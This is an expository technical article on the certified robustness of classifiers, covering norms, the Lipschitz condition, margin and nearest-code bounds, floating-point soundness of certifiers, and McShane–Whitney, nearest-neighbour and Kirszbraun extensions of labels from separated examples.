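# Lipschitz extensions of classifiers and the certified robustness of their labels

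## Why a classifier has no Lipschitz constant

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a finite list. For example, it might label an image "cat" or "seven". A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. A classifier that uses at least two labels on a connected input space has no Lipschitz constant, because its output has to jump somewhere. We therefore can't use such a constant to guarantee that a small change to the input won't change the label. The usual remedy is to determine the labels from a second function, whose outputs are real numbers that change gradually. The theory of Lipschitz extensions deals with when such a function exists and how much stability it can guarantee.

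### Inputs, norms and local robustness

We need a distance between inputs to say whether a disturbance is small. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in 784-dimensional space, and the difference between two images is another such list, v. A norm assigns v a length, written ‖v‖, which serves as the distance between the two images. Three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of the squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value.

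A statement about robustness has to name its norm, because the choice of norm can change which of two disturbances is larger. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives a disturbance of length 7.84 in ℓ1, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. Changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives a disturbance of length 0.28 in all three norms. The two disturbances are equally large in ℓ2, but the first is 28 times larger than the second in ℓ1 and 28 times smaller in ℓ∞.

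An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term after finding such alterations, often too small to see, for every image network they studied. One of their small networks for handwritten digits misclassified only 1.64% of test images. Tailored alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, whereas random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. *T-VSS* (2026) describes current vision-language models, which relate images to text, as still highly vulnerable.

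The property that adversarial examples violate is local robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input x within distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Robustness is difficult to prove because it must hold at every point within ε of x. The noise experiment shows how a classifier can pass any number of random trials around x and still fail at a nearby point that no trial hit. A proof has to cover the whole ball of radius ε at once, and the simplest way to do this is to use a limit on the rate of change.

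### The Lipschitz condition and the jump

A function F satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

distance between F(x) and F(x′) ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of F. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope of any line joining two points of the graph. If L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3, wherever the input is.

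Applying the Lipschitz condition to a classifier f requires a distance between labels, and any distance will do here. Since there are finitely many labels, the smallest distance δ between two different labels is greater than zero. Suppose that f satisfies the condition with some L > 0. Then two inputs less than δ/L apart have labels less than δ apart, so their labels are the same. Each input therefore has a ball of radius δ/L around it in which the label never changes.

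If the domain contains the straight line between any two of its points, then any x and x′ can be joined by steps along that line, each shorter than δ/L. No single step can change the label, so x and x′ have the same label, and f is constant.

The same conclusion holds on any connected domain, meaning one that nobody can split into two non-empty open sets with no point in common. Pick a label that occurs, and let A be the set of inputs that have it. Every point of A has a ball around it inside A, so A is open. Every point outside A has a ball around it outside A, by the same reasoning, so the complement is open too. Connectedness forces one of the two sets to be empty, and A is not. Hence A is the whole domain. (If L = 0, all outputs coincide and there is nothing left to prove.)

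Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, state this result for connected subsets of ordinary d-dimensional space and rightly say it is not new. They are interested in what it implies about the Lipschitz constant as a measure of stability. Consider the step function on the interval from −1 to 1, with label −1 to the left of 0 and label +1 from 0 onwards. Between −t and 0 the output changes by 2 over a distance of t, so the slope is 2/t. This is 20 when t is 0.1 and 2,000 when t is 0.001, and it grows without limit as t shrinks. But only pairs of points on opposite sides of the jump produce these slopes. The function is constant for half a unit in each direction around 0.5, so its label there is very robust.

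Another function gives rational numbers the same label as the step function and irrational numbers the opposite label. Every interval, however short, contains both labels, so no input is robust at any positive distance. Liu and Hansen object that the Lipschitz constant is infinite for both functions, even though they differ greatly in stability. They propose measuring the distance from each input to the nearest input with a different label and adding up those distances over the domain.

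The proof requires a connected domain. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) write in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded constants, that no non-constant classifier can be Lipschitz. This is true on the full d-dimensional space, the setting of their main theorem, but not on a domain made of separate pieces. On the line with the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 removed, a classifier that labels the left piece 0 and the right piece 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1/0.2, or 5. Liu and Hansen point out two drawbacks of relying on such a gap. The constant depends on the gap's width, which may shrink as more data comes in. It also depends on the numbers used as labels. Changing the right-hand label from 1 to 1000 raises the constant to 5,000, although the classification problem is the same.

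### Three meanings of "extension"

The word "extension" occurs in this literature for three different operations, and only two of them produce a Lipschitz function.

*Extension from examples* means finding a function on the whole space that takes given values at a finite set of labelled points. Distinct points in a finite set are separated by some minimum distance, so their labels always have a finite Lipschitz constant, provided that no point carries two labels. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) builds a classifier this way from the labels −1 and +1. The constant is 2 divided by the smallest distance between oppositely labelled examples. With one example at −2 labelled −1 and another at 2 labelled +1, the constant is 2/4, and one suitable function is x/2 between the examples and level beyond them. The function's sign then supplies labels for other inputs. These labels come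 from the construction and may be wrong.

*Extension from labels to scores* starts with a classifier that already labels every input, keeps its domain, and changes its outputs from labels to real numbers or vectors of real numbers. For the step function, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable score: the distance to the other class, with a minus sign on the side labelled −1. Here that score is x, which has slope 1 everywhere, and its sign gives the original label at every input. The word "extension" is used more loosely here because the score does not have to equal the label. At 0.1, for example, the label is +1 and the score is 0.1. A decoding rule recovers the label from the score, in this case by taking the sign. With K labels there are usually K scores, and the rule is to take the label with the largest score.

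The decoding rule also explains why a Lipschitz score map does not give its classifier a Lipschitz constant. The scores x and 1000x have the same sign and so yield the same labels, but the second has a Lipschitz constant a thousand times larger. As von Berg and colleagues note, the constant of the scores alone need not reflect the geometry of the decision boundary. By a convention that Brau and colleagues spell out, a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores are Lipschitz. Its constant is informative only together with the size of the scores.

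*Extension of the domain* is a device of Liu and Hansen. Their classifier has labels only on some set M, and they give every point outside M the extra label −1. Their motivation is that most arrays of pixels are not digits at all, and a digit classifier might reasonably mark them as undefined where it would otherwise label them at random. This does nothing to remove the jumps. The whole space is connected, so as soon as there are points both inside and outside M the extended classifier has no Lipschitz constant, even if a gap between the classes had given the original one. The device also turns the edge of M into a decision boundary. For the step function between −1 and 1, the input 0.9 is 0.9 away from the jump but only 0.1 away from the edge. (Liu and Hansen's own worked example takes the distance to be |x|, which leaves the extra label out.)

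Certified radii come from two kinds of extension, one from examples and the other from labels to scores. The extra label affects only how Liu and Hansen measure distance to the boundary.

### Radii, sound answers and correct labels

Lipschitz scores can change only so fast, so if the winning score is well ahead of the others, the input has to move some distance before another label can win. Brau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tool for guaranteeing this. A verifier receives a classifier, an input and a distance ε, and either establishes that the classifier is robust at that input within ε or returns "unknown". A certifier receives only the classifier and the input, and returns a radius within which the label cannot change. That radius also establishes robustness for every smaller ε. One can find a radius with a verifier by bisecting on ε, but each step requires a new verification.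 Usage varies, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses "certification" for a check at a fixed ε.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. For the step function, the label at the input 0.5 holds out to a distance of exactly 0.5. A certifier that returns 0.3 there is sound but understates the distance, and one that returns 0.6 is unsound, since −0.05 lies within that distance and has the other label. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a certifier that rejects every input never issues a false certificate. Murray calls such a certifier vacuous.

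Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from linear maps and the function max(0, t), the most common kind in this literature. In the worst case, the running time of every known method grows very quickly with the size of the network. Lipschitz-based certifiers take only milliseconds per input, but they are incomplete, so an input that fails the check may still be robust. They use one constant for the whole space, which typically overstates how fast the scores change near a particular input, so the radius they return is typically too small.

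The theorems are about functions of real numbers, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network without being sound for the deployed one. Rounding also introduces jumps, since it can shift the network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. As Murray points out, the network as executed is therefore not a Lipschitz function, even where its real-number version is.

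Murray tested how much this matters on a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image networks, a search at the standard distances found no counterexamples to the certificates for test images. False certificates existed only at distances of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights of a digit network so that huge numbers cancelled inside it. This hardly changes anything in exact arithmetic but magnifies the rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3, and the search found counterexamples for 24 of those. On a similarly altered network for small colour photographs, it found counterexamples to 7.9% of the certificates. The danger therefore seems slight for networks from a trusted source but serious when an adversary supplies the weights.

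The certifier's arithmetic can fail too. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a toy network with weights so tiny that an earlier certifier rounded its Lipschitz constant down to 0. A constant of 0 means that the scores never change, so any lead for the top score would count as proof of robustness at every distance. The correct bound was about 7 × 10⁻¹², which gives a finite radius instead of an infinite one.

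Even a sound certificate guarantees only that a label is stable. If a classifier labels a 7 as a 1, a certificate of radius 0.3 proves that it also labels every image within 0.3 of that one as a 1. The certifier cannot check whether the label is correct because it has no access to the true label. Researchers account for correctness when they evaluate a classifier on test data, where the true labels are available. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) sets the robustness radius of a misclassified input to zero. The most common summary figure, certified accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least a chosen ε. It is a lower bound on the share that are actually both correct and robust at that radius. Both conditions are necessary, because a classifier that labels every input "1"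 has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and labels that are stable at any distance, but its certified accuracy is 10% on a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits.

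## Representing labels as vectors and bounding when the label can change

A disturbance changes the label only if it moves the score vector F(x) far enough for the decoding rule to return a different one. Dividing the smallest such distance by the Lipschitz constant L gives a certified radius. That distance depends on the vectors that represent the labels and on the decoding rule.

### Codes and decoding rules

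A label code is the number or vector that stands for a label. Liu and Hansen use positive integers, which are enough for naming labels. Integers are awkward for measuring distance between three or more labels, because they put label 1 closer to label 2 than to label 3 only because of the numbering. This problem does not arise with two labels, for which the usual codes are −1 and +1, which are 2 apart.

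One-hot vectors treat any number of labels alike. Label i gets the vector eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so three labels get (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The difference between any two of these has one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and otherwise zeros. Its length is 2 in the ℓ1 norm, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. All three norms belong to a family, the ℓp norms, in which the length of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its absolute entries. Two one-hot codes are 2^(1/p) apart in ℓp, with 1/p read as 0 for ℓ∞. (Codes at unequal distances are useful when some mistakes are worse than others.)

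Two common decoding rules are nearest-code decoding, which returns the label whose code is closest to the score vector, and largest-coordinate decoding, which returns the label with the highest score. The two rules always agree for one-hot codes and the ℓ2 norm, because the squared distance from a vector v to the one-hot code eᵢ is ‖v‖² − 2vᵢ + 1, which is smallest where vᵢ is largest. Both rules need a convention for ties. Liu and Hansen use largest-coordinate decoding and return the first of any tied labels.

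### Why the Lipschitz constant needs a scale

The constant L tells us about robustness only when we compare it with a distance between codes or between scores, and the arbitrary choice of numbers for the labels then cancels. For the step function with a gap from −0.1 to 0.1, changing the labels from 0 and 1 to 0 and 1000 raised the constant from 5 to 5,000, which was one of Liu and Hansen's objections to using it. The change also moves the codes a thousand times further apart, so the code distance divided by the constant is 0.2 in both cases (1/5 and 1000/5000). Suppose we join the two pieces of each version by a straight line across the gap and decode by the nearest code. Both scores then switch label at 0, where their heights are 0.5 and 500. An input at the edge of the gap is 0.1 from the switch, which is exactly half of 0.2.

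Liu and Hansen's other objection, that the constant grows as the gap narrows, still applies. The larger constant is appropriate for an input at the edge of the gap, since the boundary is closer to it when the gap is narrower. But the input 0.9 is 0.9 away from the switch, and the quotient still gives it a radius of 0.1. The codes represent only which side of the gap an input is on, so every input on that side gets the same radius.

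### The bound for nearest-code decoding

Let F have Lipschitz constant L, let any two codes lie at least D apart, and let F(x) equal the code c of some label. The same norm on score vectors has to serve for both L and D. Then the label at x + δ is the label at x for every disturbance δ with

‖δ‖ < D/(2L).

This holds because F(x + δ) is within L‖δ‖ of c by the Lipschitz condition, and L‖δ‖ is less than D/2. Any other code is at least D from c, so by the triangle inequality it is more than D/2 from F(x + δ). Hence c is still the nearest code.

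*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) contains an instance of this bound with the codes −1 and +1. If oppositely labelled examples are at least s apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/s has the correct sign at every point less than s/2 from an example. Here D = 2 and L = 2/s, so D/(2L) is also s/2.

Trained networks rarely output a code exactly. If F(x) lies at a distance a from its nearest code, the same argument works only if a + L‖δ‖ < D/2, so the radius falls to (D/2 − a)/L. This radius can be smaller than necessary. For example, the score vector (10, 0, 0) lies 9 away from the code (1, 0, 0), so the formula gives no radius, even though the first label leads by 10 points. A bound based on that lead gives a positive radius.

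### The bound for the largest score

The margin m at an input is the largest score minus the second largest. Let y be the winning label and j any other. The lead of y over j is F_y − F_j, and we can write its change under a disturbance as an inner product:

change in lead = (e_y − e_j) · (F(x + δ) − F(x)).

Hölder's inequality bounds an inner product by the ℓq length of one vector times the ℓp length of the other, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq length of e_y − e_j is 2^(1/q), and the ℓp length of the change in F is at most L‖δ‖. So the lead changes by at most 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖. Every lead starts at m or more, so all of them stay positive as long as

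‖δ‖ < m / (2^(1/q) · L).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives this short proof. The factor 2^(1/q) is the ℓq distance between two one-hot codes. It rises from 1 for disturbances measured in ℓ1 to √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞, while the ℓp distance between the codes falls from 2 to √2 to 1. The product of the two distances is always 2. Where F equals a one-hot code, m is 1 and D is 2^(1/p), so the margin bound and the nearest-code bound give the same radius.

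For ℓ2, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) derived the factor √2 more directly in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. In the worst case, the winning score falls and a rival's score rises. The squares of these two changes add up to at most (L‖δ‖)², so the sum of the changes is largest when they are equal, and it is then √2 · L‖δ‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues define the margin as the true label's lead, so a misclassified input has a negative margin and gets no radius.

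The inequality has to be strict. For example, suppose a classifier with a single input t has the scores (t, 1 − t). At t = 0 the second label leads by 1, the Lipschitz constant L is √2 in ℓ2, and the radius is 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5. At t = 0.5 the scores are equal, so a rule that returns the first tied label switches from the second label to the first. Brau and colleagues include the endpoint in their version of the theorem, which is valid only if the decoding rule breaks ties in favour of the original label.

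With two labels a single score F is enough, and its sign gives the label. The sign cannot change until F has moved by |F(x)|, so the radius is

|F(x)| / L.

With two scores, we can apply this form to their difference, F₁ − F₂. L is then the Lipschitz constant of the difference, which is at most 2^(1/q) times that of the pair.

### When the bound is tight

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove the margin bound by starting from the change in scores needed to change the label. Some other score must at least equal the top score. The shortest such change lowers the top score by m/2, raises the runner-up by m/2 and leaves the other scores alone. Its ℓp length is 2^(1/p) · m/2, so a disturbance to the input must be at least 1/L times that length to change the label. This is the same radius, since 2^(1/p)/2 equals 1/2^(1/q).

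As Zhang and colleagues note, the bound is tight if only the Lipschitz property is known. For some map with the given margin and constant, the output takes the shortest path to a label change at the maximum rate the constant allows, so the label changes at the certified radius. The scores (t, 1 − t) give one such map. Any formula that uses only m and L and gives a larger radius is therefore wrong for some map.

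The bound may still be far too small for a particular map. The proof allows the score vector to move anywhere within L‖δ‖ of where it started, but, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* points out, not every such point can be reached from a nearby input. Suppose we add 100t to both scores in the example, making them 101t and 1 + 99t. The label depends only on the difference between the scores, which is still 1 − 2t, so the labels are the same everywhere and still change at 0.5. But because both scores now change quickly with t, the constant rises from √2 to about 141.4, and the certified radius drops to 0.005.

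### A separate constant for each pair of labels

The remedy is to bound the differences directly. Let L_yj be the Lipschitz constant of F_y − F_j. The lead of y over j cannot reach zero until the input has moved by that lead divided by L_yj. The label therefore holds within

the smallest value, over all j ≠ y, of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, prove this form and explain it with a picture. If we plot the lead against the input, the graph stays inside a double cone with its tip at the current value and sides of slope ±L_yj. The graph can't reach zero before the cone's lower side does. In the example with 100t added, the difference has Lipschitz constant 2 and the radius is again 0.5. This form never gives a smaller radius than the margin bound, since L_yj is at most 2^(1/q) · L and every lead is at least m.

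*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) starts with a separate Lipschitz constant Kᵢ for each score Fᵢ. When the input changes by δ, the lead of label y over label j can shrink by at most (K_y + K_j)‖δ‖. This bound assumes that F_y falls and F_j rises as fast as their constants allow. An appendix replaces the sum K_y + K_j with the Lipschitz constant of F_y − F_j, which cannot be larger.

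In ℓ2, the per-score bound can be stronger or weaker than the margin bound. It is weaker for the scores F₁ = u and F₂ = v on inputs (u, v), where it divides the lead by 2 and the margin bound divides it by √2. It can be stronger when an unlikely label has a very steep score, because that score raises L, which the margin bound uses for every rival, but affects K_y + K_j only when that label is the rival.

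A small case shows how the forms compare. Let the input be a pair (u, v), and let the scores of three labels be

F₁ = 1 + 3u, F₂ = 4v, F₃ = 4u.

At the origin the score vector is (1, 0, 0), the code of label 1, so the margin is 1. The difference F₁ − F₂ is 1 + 3u − 4v, and F₁ − F₃ is 1 − u. Their Lipschitz constants in ℓ2 are 5 and 1. The nearest point where the label changes is (−0.12, 0.16), at a distance of 0.2, where F₁ and F₂ are both 0.64. The table gives the radius at the origin from each form of the bound.

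| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance D between one-hot codes | 2 | 1.414 | 1 |
| Factor 2^(1/q) in the margin bound | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |
| Lipschitz constant L of the score map | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Radius from L, by nearest code or by margin | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| Radius from one constant per score | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Radius from one constant per difference | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.143 |
| True distance to another label | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.143 |

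If we drop label 3 and use F₁ − F₂ as a single score, the binary form gives |1|/5 = 0.2 in ℓ2, which is again exact.

When the score vector is away from a code, the nearest-code form gives a weaker bound than the other two. Halfway to the change of label, at (−0.06, 0.08), the scores are 0.82, 0.32 and −0.24, and the true ℓ2 distance is 0.1. The form with one constant per difference still gives 0.1, and the margin bound gives 0.5/(√2 · 5), or about 0.071. The nearest-code form gives only (0.707 − 0.439)/5, or about 0.054, because the score vector is about 0.439 from the code of label 1.

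Leino and colleagues also turn the bound into a decoding rule that can abstain. They fix a distance ε and add an extra score, the highest value of F_j + (K_y + K_j)ε over all rivals j. If the extra score is the largest, the classifier returns "not certified" instead of a label. Otherwise the label holds everywhere within ε. Two labeled inputs at most 2ε apart must have the same label, because their midpoint lies within ε of each and so has the label of each. The abstentions therefore leave a gap of 2ε between the classes. On the inputs that keep a label, the classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant, as the step functions with a gap do.

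### Slopes near the input

All of these forms use constants that hold over the whole input space. A certificate at x only needs to limit how fast the leads change near x. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give a bound of this local kind for scores with continuous gradients. Choose a distance R, and let Sⱼ(R) be the greatest ℓq length that the gradient of F_y − F_j has anywhere within R of x. The label then holds within

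the smaller of R and the lowest value, over all j ≠ y, of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / Sⱼ(R).

The bound must be capped at R because Sⱼ(R) covers only slopes within distance R of x. A larger R raises the cap but may include steeper regions, so Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the best bound. Weng and colleagues later derived the same bound from their own theorem by replacing the global Lipschitz constant of each difference with its Lipschitz constant on a ball around x. They also extended the bound to networks built from max(0, t), whose graphs have corners where no gradient exists.

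The local bound has the greatest advantage when a classifier is flat within each class and steep between classes, which is roughly what Hein and Andriushchenko expect an ideal robust classifier to look like. Suppose a score is −1 up to −0.1, rises linearly to +1 at 0.1, and stays there. Its global Lipschitz constant is 10, so the binary form gives the input 0.9 a radius of 1/10. The local bound gives 0.8, because the score is constant within that distance of the input. The true distance to the label change is 0.9.

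For linear scores the slope is the same everywhere, so the local bound reduces to the form with one constant per difference, and Hein and Andriushchenko show that it is then exact. This is why the last two rows of the table agree. For other classifiers, the bound requires an upper limit on the slopes in the ball, which can be hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such limits for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples. On handwritten digits, the limits for kernel methods were poor. The average guaranteed ℓ2 radius was between 0.037 and 0.058, while the changes that fooled the classifiers averaged between 1.91 and 3.12.

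With more hidden layers, a formula for the local slope is even harder to derive. Weng and colleagues instead estimate the maximum slope by sampling gradients around the input and extrapolating with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. The result is a useful robustness score but not a certificate, because the estimate may be below the true maximum, which would make the radius too large.

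Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global bounds on networks with one hidden layer, for digits and small colour photographs. Depending on the data and the training method, the radius from the global bound averaged between 13% and 69% of the radius from the local one. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. But their global constant was the product of the layers' constants, which is only an upper bound, so the comparison combines the loss from using a single constant for all inputs with the loss from overestimating that constant.

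Tsuzuku and colleagues separated these losses on a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images, using a constant L_yj for each pair of labels instead of the √2 form. If the last layer is linear, with a weight vector wᵢ for each label, then L_yj is at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. In the three-label case above, no layers come before the last one, so this Lipschitz constant is 1 and the bound is exact.

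For an ordinarily trained network, they estimated that overestimating the global constant made the radius about 40 times too small. Using the global constant instead of a local one reduced the radius by a further factor of only 1.13. The radius from the local constant was in turn 1.82 times smaller than the smallest change that an attack found. Most of the loss therefore came from how L was calculated. Training the network to have large margins relative to its computed constant reduced the three factors to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

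The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median change of 0.97 with which the attack had fooled the ordinary network. So, at least for a network of this size, Hein and Andriushchenko's pessimism about global constants holds for networks trained without regard to the constant but not for those trained to keep it small.

### Which classifier the certificate covers

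The proofs cover only the classifier that applies the decoding rule to F, and they guarantee its label at every point of a ball around x. The guarantee extends to a different classifier if it gives the same label as the decoded one throughout the ball, but agreement at x alone is not enough.

One of Liu and Hansen's examples shows the difference. It takes the step function with labels −1 and +1 and flips the labels at −0.5 and 0.5. The score F(x) = x has Lipschitz constant 1 and certifies the label +1 at the input 0.4 within a distance of 0.4. The altered function also labels 0.4 as +1, but it labels 0.5, which is only 0.1 away, as −1. The certificate is therefore correct for the classifier decoded from F but false for the altered function. The same error would occur if an engineer ran a Lipschitz network beside a more accurate ordinary network and attached the Lipschitz network's certificates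 to the ordinary network's labels.

If two score maps decode to the same label everywhere, a certificate for one also holds for the other. Networks often end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore compute the margin and the Lipschitz constant before that layer, and the certificate holds for the complete network.

The radius can differ greatly between such maps. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) stresses that the set of truly robust inputs depends only on the labels, but the set that a certifier approves also depends on the scores. For example, F(x) = x and a score that equals x for negative inputs and x/10 for positive ones both have Lipschitz constant 1 and the same sign everywhere. At 0.5, the first gives a radius of 0.5 and the second gives 0.05. Since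 the labels are identical, the larger radius is valid for both classifiers.

The distinction also limits what we can conclude from a theorem of Leino and colleagues about local and global constants. They prove that if a classifier's local constants certify its labels out to a distance ε at a finite set of inputs, then another classifier exists that gives those inputs the same labels and certifies them out to ε with a single global constant. In principle, then, a global constant is enough for any such set. But the new classifier may label other inputs differently from the old one. The global certificates apply only to the new classifier, so anyone relying on them has to deploy it.

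## Extending labels from separated examples

Extension from examples starts with codes that are known only at the labelled examples. Let all codes be the same distance D apart, and let 2r be the separation, the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. On the examples alone, the codes have the Lipschitz constant

L = D / 2r.

If a map on the whole space takes these values at the examples and has the same Lipschitz constant L, the nearest-code bound D/(2L) gives every example a certified radius of r.

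No classifier can guarantee a radius larger than r at every example, because the midpoint between the two closest differently labelled examples lies r from both and can have only one label. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this for Euclidean inputs and two labels. A continuous score that is positive at one of these examples and negative at the other must be zero somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of them is within r of the boundary. An extension that keeps the Lipschitz constant is therefore the best possible by this measure. Whether one exists depends on how we measure distances between inputs and between scores.

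### The largest and the smallest extension

For a single real-valued score, an extension with the same constant always exists, whatever the distance between inputs. McShane and Whitney gave explicit formulas in 1934. Suppose f has known values at examples x₁, …, xₙ and Lipschitz constant L there, and let d be the distance between inputs. Define

U(x) = the smallest of the values f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ),

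V(x) = the largest of the values f(xᵢ) − L · d(x, xᵢ).

For each example xᵢ, the triangle inequality implies that f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ) changes by at most L times the distance that x moves. U is the minimum of these functions, so it has the same property. At an example xⱼ, the term with i = j equals f(xⱼ), and every other term is at least f(xⱼ) because f(xⱼ) − f(xᵢ) ≤ L · d(xⱼ, xᵢ). So U(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ), and U is an extension of f. The argument for V is the same with the signs reversed.

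Any other extension g with constant L satisfies g(x) ≤ f(xᵢ) + L · d(x, xᵢ) for every i, so it is never above U. Likewise, it is never below V. Therefore U is the largest such extension and V is the smallest, and every weighted average of the two is also an extension with constant L.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, apply these formulas to the labels −1 and +1. Here D = 2, so L = 2/(2r) = 1/r. They also show that no function that is at least 1 on the positive examples and at most −1 on the negative ones can have a smaller Lipschitz constant.

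The choice of extension does not affect the radius guaranteed at the examples, but it can greatly affect the labels elsewhere. In the earlier case with examples at −2 (label −1) and 2 (label +1), r is 2 and L is 1/2. The largest extension U is negative only between −4 and 0, so it labels every input to the left of −4 as +1, although the nearest example is negative. The smallest extension V is positive only between 0 and 4. Both extensions certify a radius of 2 at both examples.

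### The average and the nearest neighbour

Averaging U and V removes this bias towards one label. Let d₊ and d₋ be the distances from x to the nearest positive and the nearest negative example. The formulas become

U = the smaller of 1 + d₊/r and −1 + d₋/r,

V = the larger of 1 − d₊/r and −1 − d₋/r.

If d₊ and d₋ differ by at most 2r, then U = −1 + d₋/r and V = 1 − d₊/r, and their average is (d₋ − d₊)/(2r). If the positive examples are nearer by more than 2r, then U = 1 + d₊/r and V = 1 − d₊/r, which average to 1. If the negative examples are nearer by more than 2r, the average is −1. So the average is (d₋ − d₊)/(2r), cut off at −1 and 1. Its sign is the label of the nearest example, which is the label the nearest-neighbour classifier assigns.

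Von Luxburg and Bousquet proved this equivalence, which gives the nearest-neighbor classifier a certificate. Dividing the average by L = 1/r gives a certified radius of |d₋ − d₊|/2, capped at r. The cap comes from the cut-off and is unnecessary. Without the cut-off, the score (d₋ − d₊)/2r has the same sign and still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, so it certifies a radius of |d₋ − d₊|/2 everywhere. If r = 2, an example that lies 10 from the nearest example of the other class gets a radius of 5 instead of 2. This score no longer equals the code at every example, but the certificate doesn't require that.

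These scores use the distance to a class, meaning the distance to its nearest example. A case from von Luxburg and Bousquet shows that a weighted sum of distances to individual examples is not always enough. The case can be realised in the plane with the ℓ∞ norm by placing positive examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each example is at distance 2 from the other example of its class and distance 1 from both examples of the opposite class. If the score is any weighted sum of the four distances plus a constant, the two positive examples therefore have the same total score as the two negative ones. Classifying all four correctly would require the first total to be positive and the second to be negative, so no such sum can do it.

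Exact nearest-neighbour search can take time proportional to the number of examples. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* replaces it with a search that may return an example up to 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest. When the data has low intrinsic dimension, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. The approximation changes the score, here U cut off at 1, by at most 2ε. This error can occur both at x and at the disturbed input, so the certified radius for the faster classifier is (|score| − 4ε)/L. For ε = 0.01, the radius shrinks by 0.04r.

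### Mislabelled examples

Because L depends on the closest pair of differently labelled examples, one wrong label can make it much larger. Suppose the examples at −2.2, −2.1 and −1.9 have label −1, the example at 2 has label +1, and an example at −2 is wrongly labelled +1. The separation is 0.1, so r is 0.05. The nearest-neighbour classifier assigns +1 to points between −2.05 and −1.95, so the example at −1.9 is only 0.05 from the boundary. Removing the cut-off can't increase the certified radius there, because the label does change at that distance.

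*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* handles this by dropping some examples. For a target constant L, it connects every pair of differently labelled examples that are less than 2/L apart. No score with constant L can match the codes of both examples in such a pair, so we must drop at least one. Dropping as few examples as possible while breaking every connection is the minimum vertex cover problem. With two labels, every connection joins a positive to a negative example, and fast exact algorithms exist. A simple greedy method is faster still and drops at most twice as many examples as necessary. In the five-point case, dropping the example at −2 breaks all the short connections and raises the radius at −1.9 to 1.95.

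Kontorovich and Weiss (2018), in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors*, use the greedy method for any number of labels. Dropping examples lowers the Lipschitz constant but leaves errors on the sample, so how many to drop depends on how well the resulting classifier will do on new data.

### Three ways to extend three labels

With K labels, the scores form a vector, and there are several ways to extend the codes. Consider one example for each of three labels, with Euclidean distance between inputs:

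A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0), C = (0, 3).

The distances are 4 from A to B, 3 from A to C and 5 from B to C, so the separation is 3.

Kirszbraun's theorem, also from 1934, applies to vector-valued maps. Any Lipschitz map from a subset of one Euclidean space into another extends to the whole space with the same Lipschitz constant. For one-hot codes, the constant on the three examples is √2/3, so there is a score map on the whole plane with that constant. The margin bound then gives each example a radius of 1/(√2 · √2/3) = 1.5.

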